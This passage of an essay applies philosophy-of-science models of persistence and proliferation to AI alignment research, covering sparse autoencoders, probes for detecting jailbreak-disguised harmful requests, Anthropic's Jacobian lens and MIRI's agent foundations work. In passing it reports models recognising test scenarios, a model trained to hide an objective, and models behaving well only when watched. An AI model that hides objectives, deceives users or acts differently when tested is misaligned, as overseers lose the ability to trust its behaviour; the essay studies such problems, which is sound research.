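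### Biased readers

The stubborn scientists in Zollman's model treat every result alike and resist changing their minds only because they start with strong beliefs. Real people also tend to trust evidence that fits their beliefs, which is called confirmation bias. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor added this bias to the model in 2024 and found that a moderate amount helped the group.

Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, describe a simpler version. When a scientist hears of a colleague's result, the program calculates λ, the probability the scientist would have given that result beforehand. The scientist accepts the result with probability λ^t, where t measures the strength of the bias. If t is 0, the scientist accepts every result. If λ is 10 percent, the scientist accepts the result 56 percent of the time when t is 0.25 and 32 percent of the time when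 t is 0.5. Scientists always accept their own results.

As t rose from 0 to 0.75, groups found the better treatment more often. Scientists who already preferred it kept using it through unlucky batches, so their colleagues had more chances to learn from them. The groups also took longer to agree. All unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, but some of the most biased groups still disagreed after 30,000.

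Part of this benefit may come from something like limited communication rather than from confirmation bias, because these scientists ignore much of what their colleagues report, whether or not the results fit their beliefs. A batch of 1,000 trials has so many possible results that even the most likely one, 500 successes at a success rate of 50 percent, has a probability of only about 2.5 percent. A scientist with t = 0.25 would therefore reject even that result about six times in ten. The 2024 study also included a version in which scientists considered only which treatment a result favoured and how confident they were in that treatment. Moderate bias still helped, which reduces this worry.

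Stronger bias did harm. When scientists rejected every result whose probability fell below a fixed threshold, some groups split permanently, and at high thresholds fewer members on average held the correct belief. A scientist who accepts even one unwelcome result in a hundred will eventually change sides if enough such results arrive, unlike one who accepts none. The model therefore separates persistence from dogmatism more sharply than any test of Wegener and Carey could. An observer would still struggle to tell the two apart, because a group of very slow learners looks much like a permanently divided one for thousands of rounds.

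Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, found a similar benefit in a model whose agents learn from the rewards they see others receive. This adds some support, but their agents also choose between two slot machines. If that choice represents research poorly, the agreement between the models is weak evidence about scientists.

### Did Palmer's study end the search for bacteria?

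The usual ulcer story may also be wrong. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) asked how many researchers were still working on the bacterial hypothesis just before Palmer published. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and analysed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them as one factor among several, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word formed from it. If most researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis, Palmer's study can't have been the main reason they did so.

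Researchers had other reasons for abandoning the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. Its early supporters had blamed the wrong bacteria, and later researchers could not reproduce their results. One supporter, Edward Rosenow, thought the bacteria spread from places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgery to remove these sources of infection. Treatments aimed at acid seemed to work better. In 1943 the surgeon Lester Dragstedt and a colleague introduced an operation that cuts the vagus nerve, which controls the release of acid, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which led many doctors to blame stress.

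By about 1950 some researchers thought that several causes worked together to produce ulcers, so a model with two competing treatments oversimplifies their choice.

Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a misleading study would have such an effect if everyone read it. More readers would bring more critics as well as more believers. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed the importance of silver staining. Palmer cited their paper, so an attentive reader could have found the weakness in his method. The scientists in Zollman's model can't find such weaknesses, because they accept every result they see as a fair test.

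The search covered only papers in English, and the database may have missed or mislabelled some relevant work. Too few citation records survive from the period to show how many people relied on Palmer's study. It may therefore have discouraged some researchers from returning to the bacterial hypothesis, even though it did not cause the original decline.

Moving Zollman's story to the early twentieth century does not save it. Failed replications may have discouraged researchers then, as an unlucky batch of results does in the model. But those researchers were testing the wrong bacteria, not getting unlucky results from a good treatment, and repeating the same experiments would not have corrected this. They needed a better version of the theory, and researchers in the model have no way to develop one.

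It is hard to find another case that fits the model. Scientists would have to abandon the better of two theories mainly because a misleading result had spread widely, not because of prejudice or dogmatism. Radomski and colleagues point out that such a result usually divides a field, so some scientists keep working on each theory. They conclude that the models can suggest how groups might go wrong, but have not shown that scientists have ever gone wrong in this way. In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja similarly argue that such models need two kinds of robustness test before they can count as evidence about history. *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements* adds that the models give conflicting advice and that nobody has established which kind of research each one represents.

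### Stubborn people or patient funders

In these models, a group benefits when someone keeps working on the neglected theory, whatever the reason. Strong belief, bias, ignorance of other people's results and hope of credit can all keep a person working on it. The philosopher Uwe Peters makes a similar point about values, arguing that a wish to reach a particular conclusion can make a field more reliable even when it harms the individual's thinking. A benefit to the group therefore doesn't show that a stubborn person is reasoning well, or that stubbornness is the best way to get the benefit.

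Jingyi Wu and O'Connor compared the options in 2023 and preferred funding. A research council can give most of its money to the leading theory and a small share to less promising ones. Scientists can then read everything and believe whatever the evidence supports. Because laboratories can't easily switch between theories, they suggest long-term grants for a few laboratories that specialise in unpopular work, and compensation for the career risk to their members. They generally advise against slowing communication, though brief isolation can be useful. For example, the four teams that made images of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately before comparing results, so that one team's mistake would not influence the others.

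In medicine, funding can't replace honest disagreement. A common rule in medical ethics allows doctors to enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, so a funder shouldn't pay doctors to give patients a treatment the doctors think is worse. But if some doctors really favour antibiotics and others favour acid-reducing drugs, the funder can support both. A few people who are slow to give up a theory may then keep a trial possible after most of their colleagues have lost interest.

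Stubbornness helps only if scientists hold different theories to begin with. Zollman's model builds in proliferation by giving each scientist random initial beliefs, so in a group of seven the chance that they all start out preferring the same treatment is only about 1 in 64. If Radomski and colleagues are right, hardly any ulcer researchers in the 1940s were working on bacteria, so more stubbornness would mostly have protected the theories already in favor. Someone needed to revive the bacterial hypothesis, which Feyerabend would have counted as proliferation.

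Other researchers also needed to hear about the work. From 1958 the Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, by all reports with great success. He could not get his results published or persuade the Greek authorities to accept the treatment, and they eventually fined him for continuing. He was as persistent as any scientist in Zollman's model, but he had no guaranteed audience. In the model, two colleagues see each scientist's results even in the ring.

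## Sparse autoencoders: an interpretability method judged against simple rivals

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Because a system can behave well in tests for reasons that aren't visible in its answers, some alignment researchers study what happens inside it, a field called interpretability. From about 2023, many people in the field worked on a method called the sparse autoencoder. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on the method, largely because much simpler techniques had done better, while other groups carried on. Unlike the scientists in Zollman's model, these researchers did not agree on what counts as a success.

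### A learned dictionary

A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list layer by layer to predict what comes next. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, each list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers can't read the model's concepts directly from the list, because a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and it has so many concepts that the directions have to overlap.

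A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network meant to separate these directions by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, with about ten in use at a time.

1. An encoder takes an activation x and calculates a coefficient for every entry in the dictionary. It sets a coefficient to zero if it falls below a threshold.
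2. Each entry dᵢ is a list of numbers as long as x. A decoder multiplies the entries by their coefficients zᵢ and adds a constant b, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ….
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients, and λ is the penalty for each one. Another nonzero coefficient therefore lowers L only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ.

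L has no term for meaning, but researchers hope that the most economical dictionary will consist of the model's own concepts, with one entry for baseball and another for grief. They usually label an entry afterwards by looking at the texts that give it a large coefficient. Many entries seem readable, but nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose have found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different entries, which makes it harder to believe that any one dictionary is right.

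### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind had no list of true concepts to check against, so they judged the method by its usefulness. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious safety problems one day, they should already make possible something that was hard to do without them. The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests from users, including requests that look unlike the training examples.

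The team took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to get round a model's safety training, for example by telling it to play a character. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. They trained on 4,046 examples, and the hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making alarming requests harmless.

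The simple rival was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. A sparse probe does the same with a few dictionary coefficients. The team expected linear probes to do well on familiar prompts but sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

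They found the opposite. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. Sparse probes with about 20 entries fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

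The team also trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x. This lowered the score because the dictionary had left out information that mattered for the task. On unfamiliar prompts the score fell by 0.048, so the probe would misrank about 49 pairs of requests in a thousand instead of one. On familiar prompts it fell by only about 0.002.

The autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. One dictionary entry seemed good at separating the two collections, but it was responding to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from what the autoencoders had revealed.

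### More tasks, more baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse probes in conditions that ought to favor them, such as scarce data or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage. They could also discover accidental patterns in a dataset about as well without an autoencoder. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they wrote that they "were initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong, simpler method to compare against. They had wanted the autoencoders to win, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the findings. But the study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both.

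Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested a different use in *AxBench* (2025). Researchers can steer a model by changing the coefficient of one dictionary entry while it writes. If they change the coefficient of entry d from z to α and leave everything else alone, the activation becomes

x + (α − z)d.

Doing this with the entry for baseball should make the model bring baseball into its answer. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives an overall score of zero. Sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple baselines, and prompting the model to mention the concept worked best.

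Smith and colleagues said that their own result alone would not have made them change direction. These two studies and a negative result on removing knowledge from models also influenced them. A calculation, which is not theirs, shows why several failures matter more than one. Suppose a major advance in interpretability would beat the baselines on half of such tasks and a modest tool on only a tenth. Someone who initially thought the two descriptions equally likely would give "major advance" a 36 percent chance after one failure, but only about 9 percent after four. The drop should be smaller in practice, because the four tests shared some people and methods.

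### Is a baseline a rival?

The episode resembles proliferation because the sparse probes looked much better before anyone ran a linear probe on the same task. When a sparse probe makes some mistakes on unfamiliar jailbreaks, it is easy to excuse them because the task seems difficult and the activations might not contain the answer. A linear probe that scores 0.999 on the same activations shows that they do contain it. This is the weak form of anomaly importation, in which an alternative makes a known shortcoming more serious.

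A linear probe is not a rival theory, however, because someone can use one to detect harmful requests without claiming anything about how models represent other concepts. Like sparse autoencoders, probes also assume that a direction in activation space can carry a meaning. In Lakatos's terms, the experiment compared two tools that fit the same hard core, so its result could not count against that core. A good baseline may also take only an afternoon to build, far less than the many years Feyerabend wanted scientists to spend developing radically different theories.

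The case for running baselines is stronger because they take little money or effort. The usual objection to proliferation, that it diverts money and careers from better work, hardly applies to a linear probe. Even a field without the resources to develop a second theory can check whether its favourite method does better than a trivial one.

### Did the tests address the central idea?

Defenders of the method can reply that the experiments did not test its central hypothesis, that a sparse dictionary can recover the concepts a model uses. Harmful intent may not be one of those concepts, or a simple combination of a few. In that case, a sparse probe would perform poorly even with a perfect dictionary, while a linear probe could succeed by combining many concepts. Smith and colleagues listed this possibility themselves, and also thought that their dictionaries might lack important directions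 or contain accidental patterns as well as useful concepts.

The reply defends the hypothesis against the poor results of the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell when the team used the reconstruction. The probe on the reconstruction could combine any number of concepts, so the reconstruction must have lost some of the relevant information. The reply also doesn't defend the practical claim, because people who want to detect harmful requests need a detector that works, whether or not it uses the model's own concepts.

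For steering, defenders have a stronger reply. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected the labels were at fault, since language models had written them automatically. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts by topic, and looked for dictionary entries active on posts with a particular tag. For each forum they kept the 50 best matches that passed their other checks. On several forums, steering with these entries worked almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Randomly chosen entries with the standard labels did about as badly as *AxBench* had reported.

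Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that this is only a partial rebuttal. Prompting still did better, although they point out that developers train models to follow prompts. They also tuned the strength α separately for each entry, which the earlier study had not done, and they tested topics for which the dictionary had a good entry. Someone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept may find no entry that fits. Even so, the results show that at least part of the failure in 2025 came from the labels and the choice of entries, which researchers can improve without giving up the dictionary.

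Another reply is that a linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can detect only what a researcher already suspects. A dictionary can reveal something nobody was looking for, like the question marks in DeepMind's data. The DeepMind team, which Nanda leads, kept the method for this kind of exploration, especially for investigating puzzling failures. Kantamneni and colleagues weaken the argument somewhat, because they found similar patterns by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest. But they still had to choose a property to probe for first.

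Some groups went further and revised the idea of what a dictionary entry is. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, the interpretability company Goodfire accepts that not every concept in a model is a single straight direction. It trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data containing shapes such as spheres and Möbius strips, and argues that a group of entries can recover a curved shape that no single entry captures. This revision may be a real improvement, or it may only protect the method from a failed expectation. Lakatos's standard suggests that it is an improvement if it predicts structures in real language models that simpler methods miss, and if others can then confirm them.

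### Ambitious and pragmatic research

By December 2025 the dispute had widened from sparse autoencoders to the purpose of interpretability research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic research, and invited other researchers to do the same. Ambitious researchers want to work out in detail how a model computes its answers, and expect safety benefits to follow. Pragmatic researchers start with a safety problem and ask whether people with interpretability skills are well placed to help. They measure progress on a proxy task, such as detecting disguised harmful requests, which is a smaller problem that stands in for the real one.

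One reader objected, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that people can rarely say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories, especially before inventing them. The point is fair, but Newton and Darwin, like Feyerabend's Galileo, were picked as examples after they had succeeded.

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks the pragmatic position is an unstable compromise: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." The DeepMind experiment supports part of this criticism. Smith and colleagues admitted they had not expected the linear probe to generalise so well, and a team that cared only about the score could have stopped at 0.999 without learning why it did. But the choice is less stark than yogesh suggests, because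 the experiment also led the researchers to several specific hypotheses about what their dictionaries lacked. They might never have looked for these if they had judged the dictionaries only by how readable the entries seemed.

Pragmatic researchers risk choosing a proxy task that has little to do with the real problem, while ambitious researchers risk continuing to improve a measure that matters only within their own programme. Sparse autoencoder research faced the second risk. Newer autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for the same number of entries, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warned that this measure may be a poor guide to usefulness.

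### A different lens in 2026

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that a small part of a model's activations holds the concepts the model can report and reason with, somewhat like the global workspace theory of the brain in neuroscience. This is one of the field's most ambitious studies, but its main tool is not a sparse autoencoder.

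The tool, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation h at one layer would alter the model's final activations at the same point in the text and later. The team averages this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix U that the model already uses to choose words, gives roughly

scores = UJh,

with one score for each item in the model's vocabulary. The highest scores belong to the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. When the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" came top at several layers.

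The lens needs no trained dictionary, and its labels come directly from the vocabulary. In one test, the team asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. When they swapped the lens part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in 5 percent of trials, even though the lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the representation's variance.

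Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders mainly for checks and comparisons. One dictionary entry was active on passages about neutron capture and a computer science conference, so a researcher might have labelled it "technical writing". The lens instead linked it to words such as "fake" and "fraud". When the team suppressed the entry in a blackmail test scenario, the model described the scenario as artificial in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. The entry had captured something useful that its example texts did not make obvious. Together with Jørgensen and Hansen's results, this suggests that automatic labels have been one of the method's main weaknesses.

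The lens does not fully replace sparse autoencoders. In a small test, an AI agent investigated 18 claims about six transcripts using different tools. It did modestly better with the lens than with sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one. The test was not neutral, because the correct answers came partly from a third technique, natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. The lens also misses concepts that have no single vocabulary item, and the part of the activations it describes never accounts for more than 10 percent of their variance. When the team used the lens to trace a calculation through the model, the diagrams were much less complete than those based on sparse dictionaries.

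*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes sparse autoencoders and the lens as comparable. The reviewer expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts but also more noise, and expects the lens to need fewer resources and be easier to use. The reviewer's group reproduced the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to build the lens. It could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic experiments, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was weaker.

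The Anthropic study therefore gives sparse autoencoders little new support as a method, but it supports part of the idea behind them. The team treats an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set, usually no more than 25 at a time, and takes the directions from the vocabulary instead of learning them. The team also tested its method, the Jacobian lens, against an older and simpler rival, the logit lens, which applies U directly to h. In a model that other researchers had trained to hide an objective, the Jacobian lens produced the revealing words "reward" and "bias", and the logit lens produced neither.

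### Stop, narrow or continue

The evidence supported narrowing the work on sparse autoencoders. For a known property with plenty of labelled examples, researchers should start with a linear probe and use a sparse autoencoder only if it adds something. To steer a model in a product, prompting is the better choice, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with dictionary entries as a kind of controlled damage. The case for continuing the work is strongest where researchers don't know what they are looking for, or want to test whether a particular direction causes a behaviour.

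The failures were not informative enough to justify stopping altogether. Smith and colleagues said it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and the later results on labels showed that some of the flaws were fixable. Continuing at the previous scale would have been just as hard to justify. The field had invested heavily because many people hoped the method would transform interpretability, and a method that promising should have produced more clear wins by 2025.

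DeepMind's decision came close to this middle course. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, kept the autoencoders as a tool and said what might lead it to return to them, such as progress on the method's core problems. It also recommended that others stop pursuing small improvements in reconstruction and choose a known flaw, work out its cause and check whether a change removes it. Researchers who follow that advice can stay with the method for years without being dogmatic, provided they run the strongest simple baseline each time and publish the result when the baseline performs better.

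## Agent foundations: judging persistence when time may be short

Agent foundations, an older alignment agenda, has no test as quick as checking a sparse autoencoder against a linear probe, which a researcher can do in an afternoon. Its researchers look for mathematical theories of goal-directed reasoning, because they think people must understand such reasoning before they can align an AI system far more capable than themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, supported this work for more than ten years. In 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team because its leaders no longer expected significant results in time.

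### Probabilities for unproved theorems

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is one of the agenda's best-known results. It fills a gap in ordinary probability theory, which requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, so that anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic should be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. An AI system predicting another program's behaviour faces the same difficulty, because the program's output follows from its code but may take too long to work out.

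Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market.

1. On day n the reasoner gives each mathematical sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which is its probability for φ. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true.
2. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves theorems one after another. A trader's holdings can have several possible values, depending on how the sentences that are still open turn out.
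3. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.
4. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it by following a fast program, meaning one whose running time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

Suppose a fast program lists sentences that all turn out to be theorems, and the market keeps pricing them at 30 cents. A trader can buy each one and collect a dollar when it is proved. If the trader never holds more than ten unsettled shares, it can lose at most three dollars, while its profits keep growing. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such sentences close to one dollar, often long before anyone proves them. The inductor's price for the claim that the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7 approaches 10 cents as n grows, provided no fast program can predict these digits better than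 chance.

Garrabrant and colleagues also described an algorithm that meets the definition, though it is far too slow to use. The work succeeded as mathematics, but it doesn't provide a way to make a language model honest. Its value for alignment depends on whether later work connects the theory to real systems.

### What the institute stopped

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a different and largely private programme, which looked for a way to build AI without relying on the training methods of modern machine learning. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that this programme had "largely failed". He and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Soares did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the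 underlying theory.

Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. The 2020 update called two recent results the institute's most interesting public work. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the true one.

MIRI later changed its mission. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the new top priority was public communication and policy, aimed at international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave to work independently. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

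The researchers then had to find their own funding. Abram Demski, one of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had set up a page for private donations. A new organisation, AFFINE, applied for a grant on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, according to a comment on MIRI's (2024) newsletter on the forum LessWrong.

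The work has continued in a scattered form. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page collects posts on the subject, including a 2025 paper by Kosoy and a post from November of that year on which kinds of system might be useful to study. On its website, MIRI describes alignment research as "a fairly small part of our activities". This is by choice rather than for lack of money. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI reported that it had roughly tripled its reserves.

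### Too little progress or too little time?

Research can be judged too slow only relative to the time available, so MIRI's explanations involve both progress and time. In 2020, Soares cited slow progress and limited time as reasons for ending the 2017 programme. The 2024 explanation for parting with the agent foundations team puts more weight on time. As AI capabilities advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky came to doubt that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

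Rapid progress in AI is not evidence that a theory of agency is false or that its researchers work badly, but the lack of time would have mattered less if the theory had been nearly finished. MIRI (2024) also concluded that alignment research across the whole field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Lakatos recognised only one objective reason for abandoning a programme's core, which was that a rival had overtaken it, and MIRI therefore gave up agent foundations for a different reason.

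The 2017 programme is hard for outsiders to judge because MIRI kept most of the work private. Lakatos let scientists persist with a failing programme only if they kept its record public. MIRI was unusually frank about the failure, but outsiders still cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. Someone could repeat the attempt without knowing which mistakes to avoid.

Agent foundations has a public record, but Lakatos's standard suits it poorly because theorems are not predictions of new facts. One could ask instead whether people outside the agenda use its results. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This is evidence of influence, but to show that the agenda had brought anyone closer to aligning a powerful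 system, its supporters would need a case in which a theorem changed how someone designed or tested such a system.

Those who want the work to continue base their argument on future opportunities instead. One commenter on the June newsletter wanted such research to be ready for a period when AI systems could help with it. Another pointed out that a halt to AI development is useful only if people use the extra time, and asked why an institute that campaigns for a halt would not sponsor research on the problems that remain.

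A rough calculation supports the second commenter. Suppose that agent foundations needs fifteen more years, that the chance of a long halt is 20 percent, and that without one the chance of having fifteen years is only 5 percent. The total chance of having enough time is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24,

and five sixths of it comes from the halt. People who hope for a halt therefore have more reason than others to keep slow research alive.

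Someone on MIRI's side replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The writer still considered the agenda's existence good on balance. This position is consistent, since a funder can be glad that research exists without paying for it. But if every funder took this position, nobody would fund the agenda, which would be a problem for the field.

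### A deadline that nobody chose

Feyerabend argued that any time limit philosophers might set on a programme is arbitrary. Many alignment researchers think they face a different kind of limit. If an AI system that people can't control arrives before the theory that would have made it safe, the theory comes too late to be useful.

Nobody knows what year general AI will arrive, however. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert estimate of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming arrival before 2100.

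Two scientists who agree on the merits of two research agendas can still have good reason to choose different ones if they disagree about how much time is left before powerful AI arrives. A slow agenda might need fifteen years and then have a 40 percent chance of working, while a quick one needs three years and has a 10 percent chance. Someone who expects powerful AI soon might put the chance of having fifteen years at 10 percent and of having three at 75 percent. The slow agenda then has a 4 percent chance of helping in time, and the quick one has a 7.5 percent chance. Someone who puts the chances of having enough time at 60 and 95 percent gets 24 percent for the slow agenda and 9.5 percent for the quick one.

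In his principle of tenacity, Feyerabend told scientists to choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results. With a deadline, they must choose the one that promises the most before time runs out. This gives them a reason that neither Feyerabend nor Lakatos considered for leaving a programme that has not failed. But a researcher who is tired of a hard problem can always use the deadline as an excuse. If researchers stated when they expect time to run out and why, others could check whether the date or the problem had changed.

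The field can divide its researchers between slow and quick agendas instead of planning around one date, much as Kitcher's invented group did better by splitting its work between two approaches. But cutting support gradually is harder when time may be short. A funder who halves a programme's budget every ten years would still be paying about two thirds of it after six, when on the shorter forecast the money might already be too late to help. Cutting faster frees the money sooner, but people with rare skills find other jobs and may not come back.

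### Tests on weaker systems

Scientists usually choose between rival theories by testing them, but alignment researchers want to know how systems that don't yet exist will behave. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* acknowledges that measurements of alignment currently focus on "relatively surface-level properties". It asks what would justify widely deploying a model that could cause extreme harm but generally avoids harmful actions in the laboratory.

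Passing a test today may therefore provide little evidence that a method will work on later systems. Suppose a method that will work on them has a 95 percent chance of passing a test on a current model, and a method that will fail on them has a 90 percent chance. Someone who started with even odds that a method will work should raise that probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent, after it passes. If a method that will fail had only a 20 percent chance of passing, the same result would raise the probability to about 83 percent. How much a success counts depends on how similar current and future systems are in the relevant respect, which researchers disagree about.

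Supporters of agent foundations see this as a reason to do theory, since a theorem about all reasoners of a certain kind would also apply to future reasoners of that kind. But the theorem helps only if future systems meet its assumptions, and tests on current models cannot establish that either. Experimenters can at least learn when a method fails on an easy case. If a method cannot stop a weak model from deceiving its users, there is little reason to expect it to work on a stronger one.

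A rival theory is most useful when it leads to a test that can tell the theories apart. In alignment the decisive test may come too late, which weakens one of Feyerabend's reasons for proliferation. It doesn't remove that reason, because a rival can still suggest where current tests are uninformative. For instance, someone who suspects that models behave well only when they recognise that they are being tested has a reason to compare their behaviour when they do and when they don't.

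### Dozens of agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) shows how widely researchers have spread their work. It organises about 800 links into dozens of agendas. Many entries describe how the agenda is meant to help and list some of the people involved, published criticisms, funders and a rough estimate of full-time staff.

| Agenda | Main idea | Estimated full-time staff |
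|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by improving their outputs in training | More than 500 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find directions inside a model that correspond to ideas such as deception | 50–100 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that models the world but has no goals | 1–10 |
| Brainlike-AGI safety | Learn how the brain produces social instincts and adapt this for AI | 1–5 |

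The review's companion page, *Theory*, counts ten papers on agent foundations and four on tiling agents, the problem of keeping an aligned system from modifying itself into an unaligned one. The field has thus kept something like the small reserve that Musgrave would recommend, though nobody seems to have planned its size.

Arb Research also tracks ideas that "didn't pan out". For example, it lists DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders among the company's publications for the year. This helps newcomers avoid reviving an abandoned idea under a new name. But the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to write up. A private programme like MIRI's could begin and end without appearing in the record. A more useful record would state what each group expected, what happened instead, and which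 explanations it ruled out.

The agendas are less independent than you might expect from their number. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is listed as a funder of many of them and paid for the review. It also provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI listed for 2020. AI companies employ many of the other researchers, although Arb Research puts safety staff below 5 percent of the workforce at each of the five large companies it compares. If a few funders and employers come to agree on how soon powerful AI will arrive, every slow agenda can lose support at once.

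### Should the field converge?

Researchers often describe alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", borrowing Kuhn's idea of a field that has not yet found its first paradigm. The description is mostly right, because alignment has no achievement like Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, which solved a problem that everyone recognised and showed others how to continue. Researchers do not even agree whether success with current models counts as progress on the main problem.

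It doesn't follow that the field should converge, as some people conclude, and even Kuhn thought that no recipe could force a field to mature. Alignment could reach agreement without a success like Franklin's, simply because companies hire hundreds of people for iterative alignment and almost nobody offers jobs in agent foundations. This would look like normal science from outside, but it would leave the field badly exposed if the common approach had a flaw that appeared only in more capable systems.

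Researchers can at least try to agree on what each agenda assumes and what it would contribute if it succeeded. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment assumes that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment and that models will not easily learn to deceive without practice. People working on different agendas can investigate those assumptions. Someone who rejects them would also know why good results from iterative alignment had not changed their mind, and could say which results would.

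### Cheaper research

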